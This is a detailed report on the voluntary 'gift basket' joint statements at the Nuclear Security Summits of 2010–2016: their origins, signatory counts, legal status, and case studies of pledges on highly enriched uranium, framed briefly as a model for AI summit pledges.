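# Gift basket joint statements at the Nuclear Security Summits and their use as a model for AI summits

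## What a gift basket was and how states made one

A gift basket was a voluntary joint statement signed by some of the states at a Nuclear Security Summit. National leaders held four of these summits between 2010 and 2016, aiming to keep the ingredients of nuclear bombs away from terrorists. Each summit ended in a common text that every participant had to accept, and states that wanted to go further could do so together in a gift basket. The name plays on "house gift", the planners' term for a pledge that one state made alone. Groups of participants have also signed joint pledges at the summits on artificial intelligence that governments have held since 2023, and gift baskets are one possible model for such pledges.

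### The four summits

US President Barack Obama announced the first summit in a speech in Prague in April 2009 and set a four-year deadline for securing all the world's vulnerable nuclear material. The materials that mattered most were plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU), which contains 20% or more uranium-235 and is usable in weapons. Uranium below 20% is low-enriched uranium (LEU), which can fuel a reactor but can't be used in a bomb, so many summit pledges were to replace HEU with LEU. Rohlfing's *Nuclear Security Summits* put the world's stock of weapons-usable material at more than 1,800 tonnes in 24 countries. A piece of HEU about the size of a soccer ball is enough for a detonation. About 83% of the stock was in weapons programmes, naval reactors and other non-civilian uses, and the summits dealt with the civilian remainder.

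Holgate writes in *The Nuclear Security Summits* that the White House team she led chose to invite some 50 countries from every continent. Obama wanted a group small enough for a real discussion, and a meeting outside the United Nations could avoid some of its negotiating procedures. The invited countries held more than 98% of the world's highly enriched uranium and plutonium but were, Holgate writes, "far from like-minded".

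Forty-seven national delegations attended the first summit in Washington in April 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*. Six more states joined for Seoul in March 2012, and the same 53 met in The Hague in March 2014. The last summit opened in Washington on 31 March 2016 without Russia. A few international organisations also attended, among them the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-related body that issues guidance on nuclear security. The agenda was narrow at first. Slides published by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA 2014) list nuclear safety, radiological security and disarmament among the topics the 2010 meeting did not cover. The Seoul summit added radioactive sources and, a year after the Fukushima accident, the overlap between safety and security.

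### Three kinds of outcome

The communiqué was the text shared by all participating states. In 2010 it encouraged states to convert reactors from HEU to LEU fuel and to use less HEU "where feasible". The 2012 Seoul communiqué encouraged states "in a position to do so" to announce voluntary steps on HEU by the end of 2013. Neither sentence committed any particular government to a specific action.

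That vagueness follows from the rule of consensus. If every participant must accept a text, any one of them can block a sentence until the others weaken it, so the text moves towards what the least willing state will sign. The participants' interests varied widely. Hahn (2011), presenting South Korea's plans in *2012 Seoul Nuclear Security Summit*, noted that three participants were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many others had no nuclear material and mattered mainly because smugglers might cross their territory. Gill (2020) recounts in *Coming Full Circle* that before the last summit, in 2016, the United States tried to speed up progress through informal groups working on what should follow the summits, but the full meeting of negotiators still renegotiated the results "back to familiar common denominators".

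A state could offer a house gift without anyone else's consent. Ukraine pledged in 2010 to remove all HEU from its territory by 2012, and did so just before the Seoul summit. House gifts were voluntary, but Holgate says that many came after US embassies and senior officials had pressed their counterparts and offered technical help. The official glossary of the Nuclear Security Summit 2016 defines a house gift as a "commitment or accomplishment", so a state could bring something it had already done. This makes it hard to judge additionality, meaning how much of what a state did would not have happened without the pledge. The same difficulty arises with baskets.

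The same glossary defines a gift basket as a set of specific commitments by "a subset of Summit participants", often issued as a joint statement. In one small example, France, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States set up a working group at Seoul on transport security, the protection of nuclear material while it is being moved. The group held a table-top exercise in 2013, in which officials talked through an imagined incident. At The Hague, the five states reported on it and extended the group's work to 2016. The other 48 participants did not have to agree to this work and could not stop it.

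Diplomats and scholars use the term "minilateral" for cooperation among a small group of states, whether chosen or self-selected. The summits were themselves minilateral, since most of the world's governments were not invited, and each basket involved a smaller group of the invited states. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Security Summits Welcoming Strangers Bearing Gifts* describes both as part of a wider shift from standing institutions that seek consensus to informal groups that make progress through "opt-in" contributions. According to CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*, many attendees suggested that the most substantive commitments came in baskets rather than in the communiqués.

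### From draft to signature

Senior officials called "sherpas", who prepared each summit for their heads of government, did almost all of the drafting with their deputies, the sous-sherpas, who met several times beforehand. The leaders themselves had only a few hours together to discuss nuclear security at the 2016 summit.

A lead state drafted each basket's text and recruited other states to join. Any participant could lead. Norway, long an advocate of using less HEU, drafted a basket on that subject for 2016, and Indonesia led one on national legislation at Seoul. States could also share the lead. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada’s commitments to the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit ‘gift baskets’*, Canada co-led two baskets in 2016, one of them with Spain and South Korea, and co-sponsored 15 more.

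The lead state then took its draft to the other governments. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016), a review of the whole series, reports that the planning meetings set aside time for states to introduce baskets, hear reactions and build support, though much of the work happened outside the formal preparations. Indonesia proposed a "kit" that would gather the treaties and guidance on nuclear security into one package, so that a government could bring its own laws into line with them. It explained its reasons in a non-paper, an unofficial document that diplomats use to suggest an idea without committing to it.

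The lead state took comments on its draft while it recruited signatories. A government that disliked the draft could ask for changes or stay out, but it could not block the text. The lead state still had to choose between a precise text and a long list of names. The 2012 and 2014 baskets each had between three and 35 signatories. Cann and her co-authors single out two of the Seoul baskets, one on making LEU fuel and one on medical isotopes, as very precise about what signatories would do. Both were technical projects among a handful of states. In *The Nuclear Security Summit*, an earlier report in the same series, Cann, Davenport and Williams (2014) found that some of the Seoul baskets had the same faults as the communiqué, with caveats that let states avoid specific commitments.

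Recruitment could also fail. Gill mentions that before the 2016 summit the United States quietly tried, without success, to assemble a basket among the states with nuclear weapons, as part of an effort to widen the process beyond civilian material. A basket does not need everyone's consent, but the states whose conduct is at issue must still be willing to sign.

If enough partners agreed, the group issued its statement at the summit. There was no set minimum beyond the support of at least one other state. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2015) reports that the statements had no predefined format, structure or reporting mechanism, so the results varied. According to the Arms Control Association, a Dutch-led basket of 2014 on nuclear forensics, the tracing of seized material to its source, offered finished tools such as a shared lexicon and an online training platform,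 while others listed intentions. Some baskets at Seoul mainly described work the signatories were already doing in other forums.

States could still join a gift basket after the summit. The United Kingdom kept its 2012 basket on information security open; Israel joined in 2013, and Belgium and Romania announced at a sherpa meeting in Bangkok in January 2014 that they would sign. More than half of the baskets at The Hague were new versions of ones from Seoul, and one of these was led by a state that had not signed the original. After 2014, states could also join through the IAEA. The agency can distribute a document to all its members as an information circular (INFCIRC), and once it has distributed a gift basket this way, any member can join, including those never invited to a summit.

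Indonesia's kit is an example of the work that followed a signing. VERTIC, a non-profit organisation that helps states put treaties into law, wrote a first draft with the Indonesian government in 2013. The signatories and several international organisations received it for comment that August and met to discuss it in November. By early 2015, more than a dozen countries had asked for a review comparing their laws with the kit.

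### Where the idea came from

There were no gift baskets at the 2010 summit. They first appeared at Seoul, and the usual account is that the United States introduced them in 2011, while governments were negotiating that summit's outcome. Oneindia's 2016 news report *India to finally join nuclear security 'gift baskets'* gives this account.

Sources from the time support the rough date better than they support the American authorship. Sherpas met in Helsinki on 4 and 5 October 2011 and adopted five principles for the Seoul communiqué, including that national commitments would stay voluntary and that the summit would create no new regime for nuclear security. Arms Control Today's *End of Nuclear Security Summits Mulled*, which covers the meeting, does not mention joint pledges. In slides that December, Hahn, South Korea's sous-sherpa, mentioned "housegifts" and securing new national commitments,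 but not gift baskets. This does not rule out an American proposal in the autumn, because slides for an outside audience might well leave out an idea still under negotiation. The term was in use by March 2012. Cann (2012), writing before the summit, expected that some countries might make regional or multilateral commitments, or "gift baskets", alongside their house gifts.

American officials discussing the Seoul summit in 2012 did not claim to have invented the gift basket. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jay Carney* in Seoul on 27 March, Shawn Gallagher of the National Security Council told reporters that the individual pledges of 2010 had evolved into collective action, but he did not say who had started it. Two weeks later in Washington, the State Department's Bonnie Jenkins reviewed the results in *Taking Stock of the 2012 Seoul Nuclear Summit*. Jenkins (2012)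 credited particular baskets to Indonesia and the United Kingdom, and separately listed several other texts, including the one on medical isotopes, as "joint statements". Later writers call all of these gift baskets, so the terminology had evidently not settled yet. An American origin is plausible because Washington ran much of the process, but the evidence for it comes from later reports and not from a document from 2011.

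### What "politically binding" meant

No gift basket was legally binding on the states that joined it, whether at a summit or later through the IAEA, and the wording reflects this. For example, the *Joint Statement on Enhancing the Security of the Maritime Supply Chain* (GovInfo, 2014) "records the intent" of 13 states to "seek enhanced measures" for removing stray nuclear and radiological material from the supply chain.

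Cann, Davenport and Parker nevertheless call the summit pledges "politically binding", in a fairly modest sense. A head of government or a senior official had made the promise in front of other leaders and the press, and there was an "implied expectation" that leaders would return two years later to discuss what their countries had done. Gary Samore, Obama's chief negotiator for the summits, said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on the President's Upcoming Trip* that the summit was an "action-forcing event", because governments are more likely to act once their leaders have a personal stake in a commitment.

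There is some evidence that the approach worked, at least for house gifts. The Arms Control Association estimated that states had carried out about 80% of their 2010 pledges before the Seoul summit, and Jenkins put the figure at 90%. But governments had chosen these tasks themselves and may have nearly finished some of them before announcing them, so the high completion rate is weak evidence of how much the summit influenced them.

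At an early planning meeting for the Seoul summit, governments rejected a proposed reporting template and objected to having to report on non-binding promises at all. More than 90% of participants still submitted national progress reports in 2012 and again in 2014, but they chose their own formats and the quality varied. Follow-up on a gift basket depended on the state that led it. The United Kingdom surveyed the signatories of its information security basket on what they had done, and at a meeting in Bangkok the group agreed how it would report at the Hague summit. Other lead states made no such arrangement.

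The pressure also depended on the prospect of another summit. A state that signed at Seoul or The Hague could expect to face the same leaders within about two years. In 2016 the signatories knew there would be no more summits, and about 40 of them used a last basket to set up a Nuclear Security Contact Group, where officials would keep meeting without their leaders.

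## How many gift baskets there were and who signed them

States issued 45 gift baskets: 13 in Seoul in 2012, 14 in The Hague in 2014 and 18 in Washington in 2016. These figures come from *Nuclear Disarmament Summits* (Davenport 2024), an Arms Control Association report with an appendix that covers the baskets by subject.

Seventeen of the 45 gift baskets renewed earlier ones. Eight of the 14 at The Hague renewed baskets from Seoul, and nine of the 18 in Washington renewed baskets from Seoul or The Hague. The 45 therefore cover 28 separate subjects, of which 13 date from 2012, six from 2014 and nine from 2016.

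### The 28 subjects

The table gives the number of signatories to each basket in the years it appeared. "Yes" means that states issued the basket but the works used here give no number, and a blank means no basket that year. The 2012 and 2014 numbers are based on the lists of names in two reviews by Cann and colleagues, published in 2014 and 2015. The 2016 numbers come from Davenport and from Kile's chapter *International cooperation to enhance nuclear security*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Several of the lead states for 2016 appear in the White House's *Fact Sheet on Joint Statement on High-Density Fuel Development* and the fact sheets published with it.

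| Subject | Lead state, where known | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and support centres | Italy (2014) | 24 | 31 | yes |
| Radioactive sources | Germany, then US, then France | 24 | 23 | 28 |
| Countering nuclear smuggling | Jordan | 19 | 20 | yes |
| Transport security | Japan (2012, 2014) | 5 | 5 | yes |
| High-density LEU fuel for research reactors | | 4 | 5 | yes |
| Nuclear information security | UK | 31 | 35 | |
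| National legislation kit | Indonesia | 19 | 29 | |
| Work of the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism | US and Russia | 6 | 7 | |
| Work of the Global Partnership against weapons of mass destruction | | 24 | | |
| Outreach to states outside the summits | | 7 | | |
| Medical isotopes made without HEU | | 4 | | |
| Securing Semipalatinsk, a former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan | | 3 | | |
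| Nuclear terrorism (general statement) | | 3 | | |
| Strengthening nuclear security implementation (following IAEA guidance) | US, South Korea, Netherlands | | 35 | |
| UN Security Council Resolution 1540 | South Korea and Canada (2014) | | 32 | yes |
| Nuclear forensics | Netherlands, then Australia | | 24 | yes |
| Comprehensive approach, including military material | | | 15 | yes |
| Maritime supply chain | US, then UK | | 13 | yes |
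| Countries free of HEU | | | 12 | |
| Nuclear Security Contact Group | | | | 40 |
| Cyber security | | | | 29 |
| Insider threats | | | | 27 |
| National systems for detecting nuclear material | Finland | | | 24 |
| Preparing for and responding to nuclear terrorism | | | | 24 |
| Minimising civilian HEU | Norway | | | 22 |
| IAEA fuel bank for LEU | | | | 18 |
| Consolidated reporting | | | | 17 |
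| Certified training | Canada | | | 12 |

Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, requires every UN member to adopt laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. *Letter dated 6 May 2014 from the Permanent Representative of Canada* (Rishchynski, 2014), addressed to the UN Secretary-General, names the two states that led the gift basket on the resolution.

Sources sometimes differ by one or two on how many signatories a basket had. The legislation kit had 18 or 19 at Seoul, depending on whether Indonesia counts as a supporter of its own proposal. Davenport lists six for the outreach basket and leaves out Nigeria. Cann and colleagues include Nigeria, which hosted two of the outreach meetings. The 24 partners that the White House listed for the Global Partnership include Ireland and the European Union. Neither was among the 53 states at the summit, so only 22 of the signatures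 came from summit states.

The count of 28 subjects also depends on how the subjects are divided. Davenport treats medical isotopes, HEU-free countries and minimising civilian HEU as three subjects, and the pledges in those baskets did differ. The 2016 cyber security basket counts as a new subject, although the 2012 basket on information security already included a suggestion that governments apply IAEA guidance on computer security at nuclear sites. Combining the first three subjects into one, and cyber security with information security, would reduce the count to 25 but leave the total at 45 statements.

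Only five subjects lasted through all three summits, and 16 appeared just once. Sometimes a subject did not return because the work was finished or nearly finished. The Semipalatinsk statement, for example, announced that three governments had secured the plutonium left in the site's tunnels. Another subject lapsed for political reasons. The Global Partnership is a funding programme that the Group of Eight (G8) industrialised countries set up in 2002. Cann and colleagues report that it could not issue a second basket in 2014 because Russia had intervened in Ukraine and lost its place in the G8. The Global Initiative, a separate partnership co-chaired by Russia and the United States, did issue a second basket, but only because its members had finished the text well before the summit.

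### Why other totals are in circulation

The Arms Control Association's own fact sheet lists 21 baskets for 2016, three more than Davenport. The official list, the Nuclear Security Summit's *2016 Gift Baskets*, also has 21 entries, but three are supporting documents: an appendix to the reporting basket, best practices for the maritime basket, and guides to transport by air, rail, road and sea. The other 18 match Davenport's subjects one for one, and Kile also counts 18.

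Kile separates the 18 gift baskets from nine "joint statements" made at the same summit, which contained commitments among particular governments that did not intend others to join. Nobody seems to have made this distinction in 2012, when officials used the two terms loosely. A strict reader could use it to exclude some of the early baskets, most obviously Semipalatinsk, since only three states took part in that project.

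In 2016, the leaders of the Global Initiative also issued another report on their work, the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on the Contributions of the Global Initiative*. The UK government says it came out before the summit. It closely resembles the group's gift baskets of 2012 and 2014 but is not on the official list, so it is unclear whether it counts as one. Including it would bring the total to 19 for 2016 and 46 overall.

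For 2014, Cann and colleagues list 14 joint statements, 12 of them signed by the United States. Contreras (2014), in *Nuclear Security Summit Joint Commitments*, a post for Harvard's Belfer Center, credits the United States with 16, all but two of those on offer, which implies a total of 18. The difference probably comes from bilateral statements. The Nuclear Security Summit's *2014 Joint Statements* page includes five that the United States made separately with Belgium, Italy, Japan, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

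Adding the five bilateral statements to the 14 baskets gives 19, one more than Contreras's total. But Contreras's figures for several individual states are also one lower than the lists of names give. South Korea has 11 instead of 12, and Georgia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have nine each instead of ten. Japan and Kazakhstan also have nine instead of ten if their bilateral statements are included. The numbers all fit if Contreras counted the five bilateral statements and missed one basket that all of these states had signed. A bilateral statement is not a gift basket in the usual sense, so 14 is the better figure.

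All the sources count 13 gift baskets for the 2012 Seoul summit, but their lists differ. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet includes a plan by Canada, Mexico and the United States to convert a Mexican research reactor to low-enriched uranium, and omits the Global Partnership statement. Davenport and Cann and colleagues include the statement and omit the reactor plan. Counting both would bring the total to 14. None of these disagreements changes the overall total by more than a few baskets, and the rest of the count here follows Davenport.

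### How many states took part

The participation figures for Seoul also conflict. Davenport writes that about 80% of the 53 states signed at least one basket. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet gives 48 states, or 91%. Cann and colleagues count 42, or 79%, which matches the number of states named on their 13 lists.

The figure of 48 signatory states given for Seoul is probably the combined total for Seoul and The Hague. Forty-two states signed at least one gift basket at Seoul, and six others signed at least one at The Hague: Argentina, Armenia, Brazil, Egypt, Romania and South Africa.

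At The Hague, 46 of the 53 states (87%) signed at least one basket. The seven that signed none were Azerbaijan, China, Gabon, India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Nigeria and Thailand had signed baskets at Seoul. At the last summit, China and India joined the 2014 basket on following IAEA guidance, so at least 50 of the 53 states signed a basket over the series. Azerbaijan, Gabon and Saudi Arabia are on none of the lists from 2012 or 2014.

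A state counts toward these percentages if it signed even one basket, so the number of signatures is a more informative measure. Summit states signed 171 times at Seoul, where there were 13 baskets, and 286 times at The Hague, where there were 14. The median number of signatories per basket rose from seven to about 21. At Seoul, seven of the baskets were small projects or statements with seven signatories or fewer. The growth at The Hague came mostly from states joining broad texts on subjects such as legislation, training and Resolution 1540. The trend continued in 2016, when the smallest of the nine new baskets had 12 signatories and the largest, which set up the Nuclear Security Contact Group, had 40. The often-quoted range of three to 35 signatories dates from before that final summit, so it doesn't include the Contact Group basket.

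More signatures did not necessarily mean more commitment, given the trade-off between a long list of names and a precise text.

Membership also changed between summits. Of the eight baskets that states renewed in 2014, seven gained signatories, and three of those also lost some. Thailand left the information security basket and five other states joined. The training basket lost four states and gained 11. Turnover was heaviest in the radioactive sources basket, where nine of the 24 original signatories did not sign the 2014 text and eight new states did. Cann and colleagues found no clear reasons for the departures and suggest that they may simply reflect how improvised the process was. Some states may also have left the radioactive sources basket because the second text had a deadline and the first did not.

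The United States was one of the eight newcomers to that basket and led the new version. At Seoul in 2012, it had signed all 12 of the other baskets. It signed 12 of 14 in 2014, giving it more signatures over the two summits than any other state. South Korea signed nine baskets at Seoul and 12 in 2014.

Leadership was more widely spread. At least 14 states led or co-led a basket, including Jordan and Indonesia as well as the summit hosts and the large Western governments. A few subjects passed from one lead state to another, as forensics did from the Netherlands to Australia, so a basket could evidently continue without relying on the government that had started it.

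### The states with the most nuclear material

Contreras observed that Russia, which had more nuclear material than any other country, signed only one statement at The Hague. Pakistan also signed one, and China and India signed none. Eight of the world's nine nuclear-armed states came to the 2012 and 2014 summits, all except North Korea, and their records vary enormously:

| State | Baskets signed in 2012 (of 13) | Baskets signed in 2014 (of 14) |
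|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 10 |
| France | 7 | 8 |
| Israel | 1 | 5 |
| Russia | 3 | 1 |
| Pakistan | 1 | 1 |
| China | 0 | 0 |
| India | 0 | 0 |

A large stock of material did not by itself keep a state from signing, since the United States is at the top of this table. The division looks political, because the United States and its closest partners signed many statements while the four states at the bottom signed few or none. Eight countries are too few to establish a cause, and secrecy may also have mattered. Contreras describes India as secretive about how it protects its material.

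Among the reluctant states, Russia signed four baskets, one on the Global Partnership, one on the Semipalatinsk project and two on the Global Initiative. It already belonged to or helped to run all three. Pakistan signed the two baskets on training centres while it was setting up a centre of its own. These texts mostly described work in progress, so signing them meant taking on little that was new.

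The basket on following IAEA guidance committed its signatories to more, and Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 13* noted in 2014 that Russia, China, India and Pakistan were not among the 35 that signed. China and India joined in 2016. Russia did not attend that year's summit, complaining, according to Kile, that small groups of states were using the meetings to write guidelines for international organisations with much wider memberships.

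A government could sign few baskets and still be active on nuclear security. Russia took back HEU reactor fuel from Kazakhstan and Poland in September 2014, six months after declining nearly every basket at The Hague. China converted a research reactor to LEU in March 2016, before it had signed any basket. The number of signatures measures how willing a state was to make joint promises at the summits, and some governments preferred to work bilaterally or through the IAEA.

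If the aim is to protect nuclear material, the 87% participation rate at The Hague is too favourable a measure because it counts every state equally, even though Russia's absence mattered far more than Gabon's. An opt-in pledge can attract dozens of states with little or no weapons-usable material and miss a few that hold a lot of it.

Even with the American, British and French signatures, there was another gap. Most of the world's weapons-usable material is outside civilian use, and Kile points out that the international rules for protecting such material apply only to the civilian part. One basket, the "comprehensive approach" statement of 2014, addressed the military stocks by calling on states with nuclear weapons to report regularly on the security of their arsenals. Fifteen states signed it, none of which had nuclear weapons. They included Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Mexico and South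 Africa. It was the only basket that Egypt and South Africa signed at either of the first two summits that had baskets.

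## Highly enriched uranium: four pledges of different kinds

Four of the 28 subjects concerned civilian HEU. Two baskets from Seoul were technical projects, each involving four states. One was to make medical isotopes without HEU, and the other was to develop a new reactor fuel. At The Hague, 12 states announced that they had no HEU left. In Washington, 22 states signed a general pledge to minimise civilian use of HEU.

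### Where civilian HEU is used

Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments, materials testing and industry, and generally do not generate electricity. According to World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026), most research reactors built up to the late 1970s were designed for HEU, sometimes with as much as 93% uranium-235. Many belong to universities or civilian institutes. Enrichment is one of the hardest steps in making a uranium bomb, and anyone who stole enough of such fresh fuel could skip it.

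The other main use is in medicine. Hospitals use technetium-99m to diagnose heart disease and cancer, in more than 40,000 procedures a day in the United States. It comes from the decay of molybdenum-99, which producers make by irradiating pieces of uranium, known as targets, in a research reactor and then extracting the molybdenum. A reactor can therefore run on LEU fuel and still irradiate HEU targets. The Dutch reactor at Petten did so for more than a decade after switching to LEU fuel in 2006, according to NucNet's *Breakthrough for NRG as Petten becomes first facility in Europe*. *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026), by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), estimates that isotope producers used 40 to 50 kg of HEU a year at the turn of the century, more than enough for one bomb.

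Governments had been working on both uses long before the summits. According to Pomper (2012), the United States and the Soviet Union began programmes in the late 1970s and early 1980s to stop the use of weapon-grade uranium in research reactors abroad, and the American programme had converted 76 reactors to LEU by late 2011. In 2004 the US Department of Energy combined fuel development, reactor conversion and the return of HEU fuel in one programme, the Global Threat Reduction Initiative (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2017). The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) ran this work throughout the summit years.

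The scale of these programmes makes it hard to credit the baskets with much of the overall progress. According to a US National Academies study cited in Dalton (2016), *HEU 'Minimisation Programme' Is Needed On Worldwide Scale, Says Report*, more than 90 research reactors had converted or shut down since 1978, over 26 of them since 2009, and 74 civilian reactors still used HEU, had it on site or planned to use it.

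### Medical isotopes, 2012

Belgium, France, the Netherlands and the United States signed the isotope basket, and each had a part in the supply chain. The United States provided the HEU, French firms made it into targets, and producers in Belgium and the Netherlands extracted about half of the world's molybdenum-99.

The pledge had a date but was weaker than it first appears. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *U.S. to supply HEU to European countries while they pursue conversion* (2012) quotes the pledge, in which the three European states, working with the United States, "reaffirm their determination to support conversion" of their industries by 2015. The governments promised to support a change that the producers would have to make, and the date was subject to regulatory approval. The word "reaffirm" suggests that the policy was older than the basket, as does NucNet's report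 that the conversion project at Petten began in 2011.

By the end of 2013 it was clear that the Dutch plant would be late. Its owner was Mallinckrodt, a spin-off of the medical company Covidien. In a presentation at a White House meeting that December, Mallinckrodt said it would probably need HEU shipments throughout 2015 and 2016. This was embarrassing for the Netherlands, which was about to host the next summit.

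Three American specialists, Alan Kuperman, Frank von Hippel and Edwin Lyman, complained to the Dutch foreign minister in January 2014. In their letter, the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *Netherlands Not Fulfilling Pledge from 2012 Nuclear Security Summit* (2014), they blamed Mallinckrodt for refusing American money and technical help. They cited Department of Energy slides from the same White House meeting indicating that the department had offered the company aid. Producers in Belgium and South Africa had accepted such aid, but Mallinckrodt had not.

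The company had partly blamed reactor shutdowns, but the letter rejected this explanation because only one of the three reactors that irradiated Mallinckrodt's targets had shut down. It acknowledged that extracting molybdenum from LEU targets was difficult, but noted that producers in Argentina and South Africa had done it. Nextgov's *Weapons-Grade Uranium Not a Must for Nuclear Medicine, Dutch Figure Says* (2014) reports that activists also argued that Mallinckrodt had moved resources from the conversion to its reactor problems, and that American aid could have replaced those resources.

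Dutch and American officials rejected this account. The Dutch sherpa told reporters in June 2014 that he was "absolutely convinced" the company was doing what it needed to do. American officials told Cann and colleagues that December that technical problems had slowed the work by up to two years.

Later events mostly support the officials. Mallinckrodt's isotope business, which became Curium, began working with NNSA in 2014, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Collaborates With Global Healthcare Company To Complete Conversion Of Mo-99 Production*. NNSA helped it develop new targets and design, build and test new processing equipment, but the conversion still took until about the end of 2017. The Belgian producer, the Institute for Radioelements (IRE), had accepted American aid before the dispute, and in 2014 Belgian officials said its conversion was on schedule, but it finished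 five years after the Dutch plant. Earlier aid might have saved Mallinckrodt some time, but a lack of aid can't explain most of the delay across Europe.

The work was slow because many parties had to approve it. Reactor operators had to qualify the new targets for irradiation, the producers had to modify specialised equipment, and nuclear and medical regulators had to review the results. IRE's customers also had to amend the licences for their own drugs.

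| Producer | Country | Signed the 2012 basket? | Converted to LEU targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Nuclear Science and Technology Organisation | Australia | No | Always used LEU |
| NTP Radioisotopes | South Africa | No | 2017 |
| Curium, formerly Mallinckrodt | Netherlands | Yes | Late 2017 or January 2018 |
| IRE | Belgium | Yes | March 2023 |

These dates come mainly from NNSA, which puts the Dutch conversion in 2018. Curium (2018) announced that it had converted its processing facility in late 2017. Fornell (2019) reported that IRE was by then the only producer still using HEU, and that it had asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for more, to last until it completed its conversion in 2022. IRE (2020) announced its first commercial batch of LEU-based molybdenum in April 2020. In March 2023, IRE (2023) announced that it had converted its whole process, including the production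 of iodine-131 for treating thyroid cancer. That was more than seven years late, but the industry no longer used HEU targets.

IRE said that its conversion fulfilled the 2012 joint statement, and NNSA described its own aid as fulfilling a summit commitment. A US law was also a cause. Curium credited the American Medical Isotopes Production Act of 2012, which it said effectively required conversion by January 2020. Under the same law, a ban on exporting HEU for isotope production took effect after two cabinet secretaries certified in December 2021 that enough molybdenum-99 was being made without HEU to supply American patients.

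The order of conversion is another reason not to give the basket too much credit. South Africa had not signed it, yet its producer switched to LEU before the two European producers, whose states had signed. All three producers that switched had American financial and technical help.

The basket's most likely contribution was a public deadline. Just before one government hosted a summit, Kuperman and his colleagues could point out that it was about to miss that deadline. Mallinckrodt began working with NNSA the same year. The timing suggests that the letter may have influenced this, although the offer of aid came before the letter.

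Kuperman used the deadline again in 2016, this time telling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a planned US export of HEU for European isotope production would contradict the Seoul pledge, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *By exporting HEU to Europe United States contradicts its own Nuclear Security* (2016). The charge is weak on a literal reading, because the same statement said the United States was prepared to supply HEU "until this conversion has taken place". A signatory could therefore miss the deadline and keep receiving HEU, which protected patients from a shortage but removed the most obvious penalty for being late.

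### High-density fuel, 2012 to 2016

The second Seoul basket dealt with reactors that could not switch to existing LEU fuel. A reactor's neutron output depends on how much uranium-235 is in its core. If enrichment falls from 93% to just under 20%, the fuel must contain about 4.7 times as much uranium to hold the same amount of uranium-235. Many research reactors have room for the extra uranium, but high-performance ones have small cores, so they need fuel with more densely packed uranium.

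The most promising material was a uranium-molybdenum alloy. Engineers were working on two versions: a powder dispersed in aluminium, and a solid ("monolithic") foil made almost entirely of the alloy. In the White House's *Joint Statement on Quadrilateral Cooperation on High-density Low-enriched Uranium Fuel Production* (2012), Belgium, France, South Korea and the United States agreed to develop the powder version together.

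Cann and colleagues describe a plan with four steps:

1. The United States would supply South Korea with LEU, and it sent 110 kg.
2. South Korea would turn the uranium into a fine uranium-molybdenum powder, and it made 100 kg.
3. The French manufacturer CERCA would make the powder into fuel.
4. France and Belgium would test the fuel in their high-performance reactors, and experts would judge whether industry could produce it efficiently.

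The first two steps went as planned. Then a fuel test failed, and the partners had to go back to very small plates before moving up again to medium and full-size ones. South Korea agreed to supply any extra powder they needed. The failure delayed the project but didn't end it, and because each partner had a defined task, they knew which part of the work to repeat.

Germany joined in 2014 through the White House's *Multinational Cooperation on High-Density Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Development* (2014). Its FRM II reactor near Munich ran on HEU, so it had an interest in the new fuel. The five states also agreed to share the fuel's benefits with other countries while protecting sensitive information. A third basket covered the subject in 2016.

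Ten years later, neither FRM II nor BR2, Belgium's high-performance reactor, has converted. BR2 is closer to converting. Its operator, the research centre SCK CEN, has completed the fuel qualification and safety analysis and sent its safety case to the Belgian regulator, according to gHale's *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel* (2026). SCK CEN hopes for approval in 2027 and would begin converting the reactor's systems soon afterwards. In 2023, NNSA expected the last of the six research reactors with a major role in molybdenum-99 production to convert in 2026. It didn't name the reactor, but the description fits BR2, which helps to produce about a quarter of the world's supply.

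BR2 was particularly hard to convert because its operators can rearrange the core between 30-day cycles to suit different users, so the safety case had to cover many arrangements. More than a dozen specialists from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States have supported the conversion during a decade of work. Belgium and the United States were partners in the fuel basket, but Argonne had been helping to convert reactors for decades before that.

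FRM II is further behind. In November 2026, World Nuclear News reported that Framatome, CERCA's parent company, had made the first two plates for the reactor's new fuel at their final dimensions. The plates were made to show that the manufacturing process works. They contain depleted uranium and will never go into the reactor. The next stage is a test assembly with LEU plates, and irradiation tests are due in 2028.

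The German project also uses a different fuel design from the one originally planned. In 2014, Germany was working on the powder with Belgium and France, while the United States was testing the foil. FRM II's new fuel is a foil. The Technical University of Munich, which runs the reactor, has worked with Framatome on the conversion since 2019. The basket may have helped these institutions work together, but Bavaria and the European Union have paid for the recent progress.

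The fuel basket's signatories carried out the early steps and kept cooperating after a serious setback, but they had not qualified the new fuel by the time the summits ended. At least 26 reactors converted or shut down between 2009 and early 2016, and they must have done so without that fuel.

### Countries free of HEU, 2014

Twelve states signed this basket at The Hague: Chile, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Georgia, Hungary, Mexico, Romania, South Korea, Sweden, Turkey, Ukraine and Vietnam. They announced that they had no HEU on their territory and encouraged other states to do the same before the 2016 summit. Kazakhstan and Singapore joined them in welcoming efforts to eliminate the material.

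This statement reported an achievement more than it made a promise, since none of the signatories had any HEU left to remove. Denmark, Georgia, South Korea and Sweden had none before the summit process began. Romania, Turkey and Chile removed their last HEU between June 2009 and March 2010, before the first summit opened. Only the other five did so between the first summit and the third.

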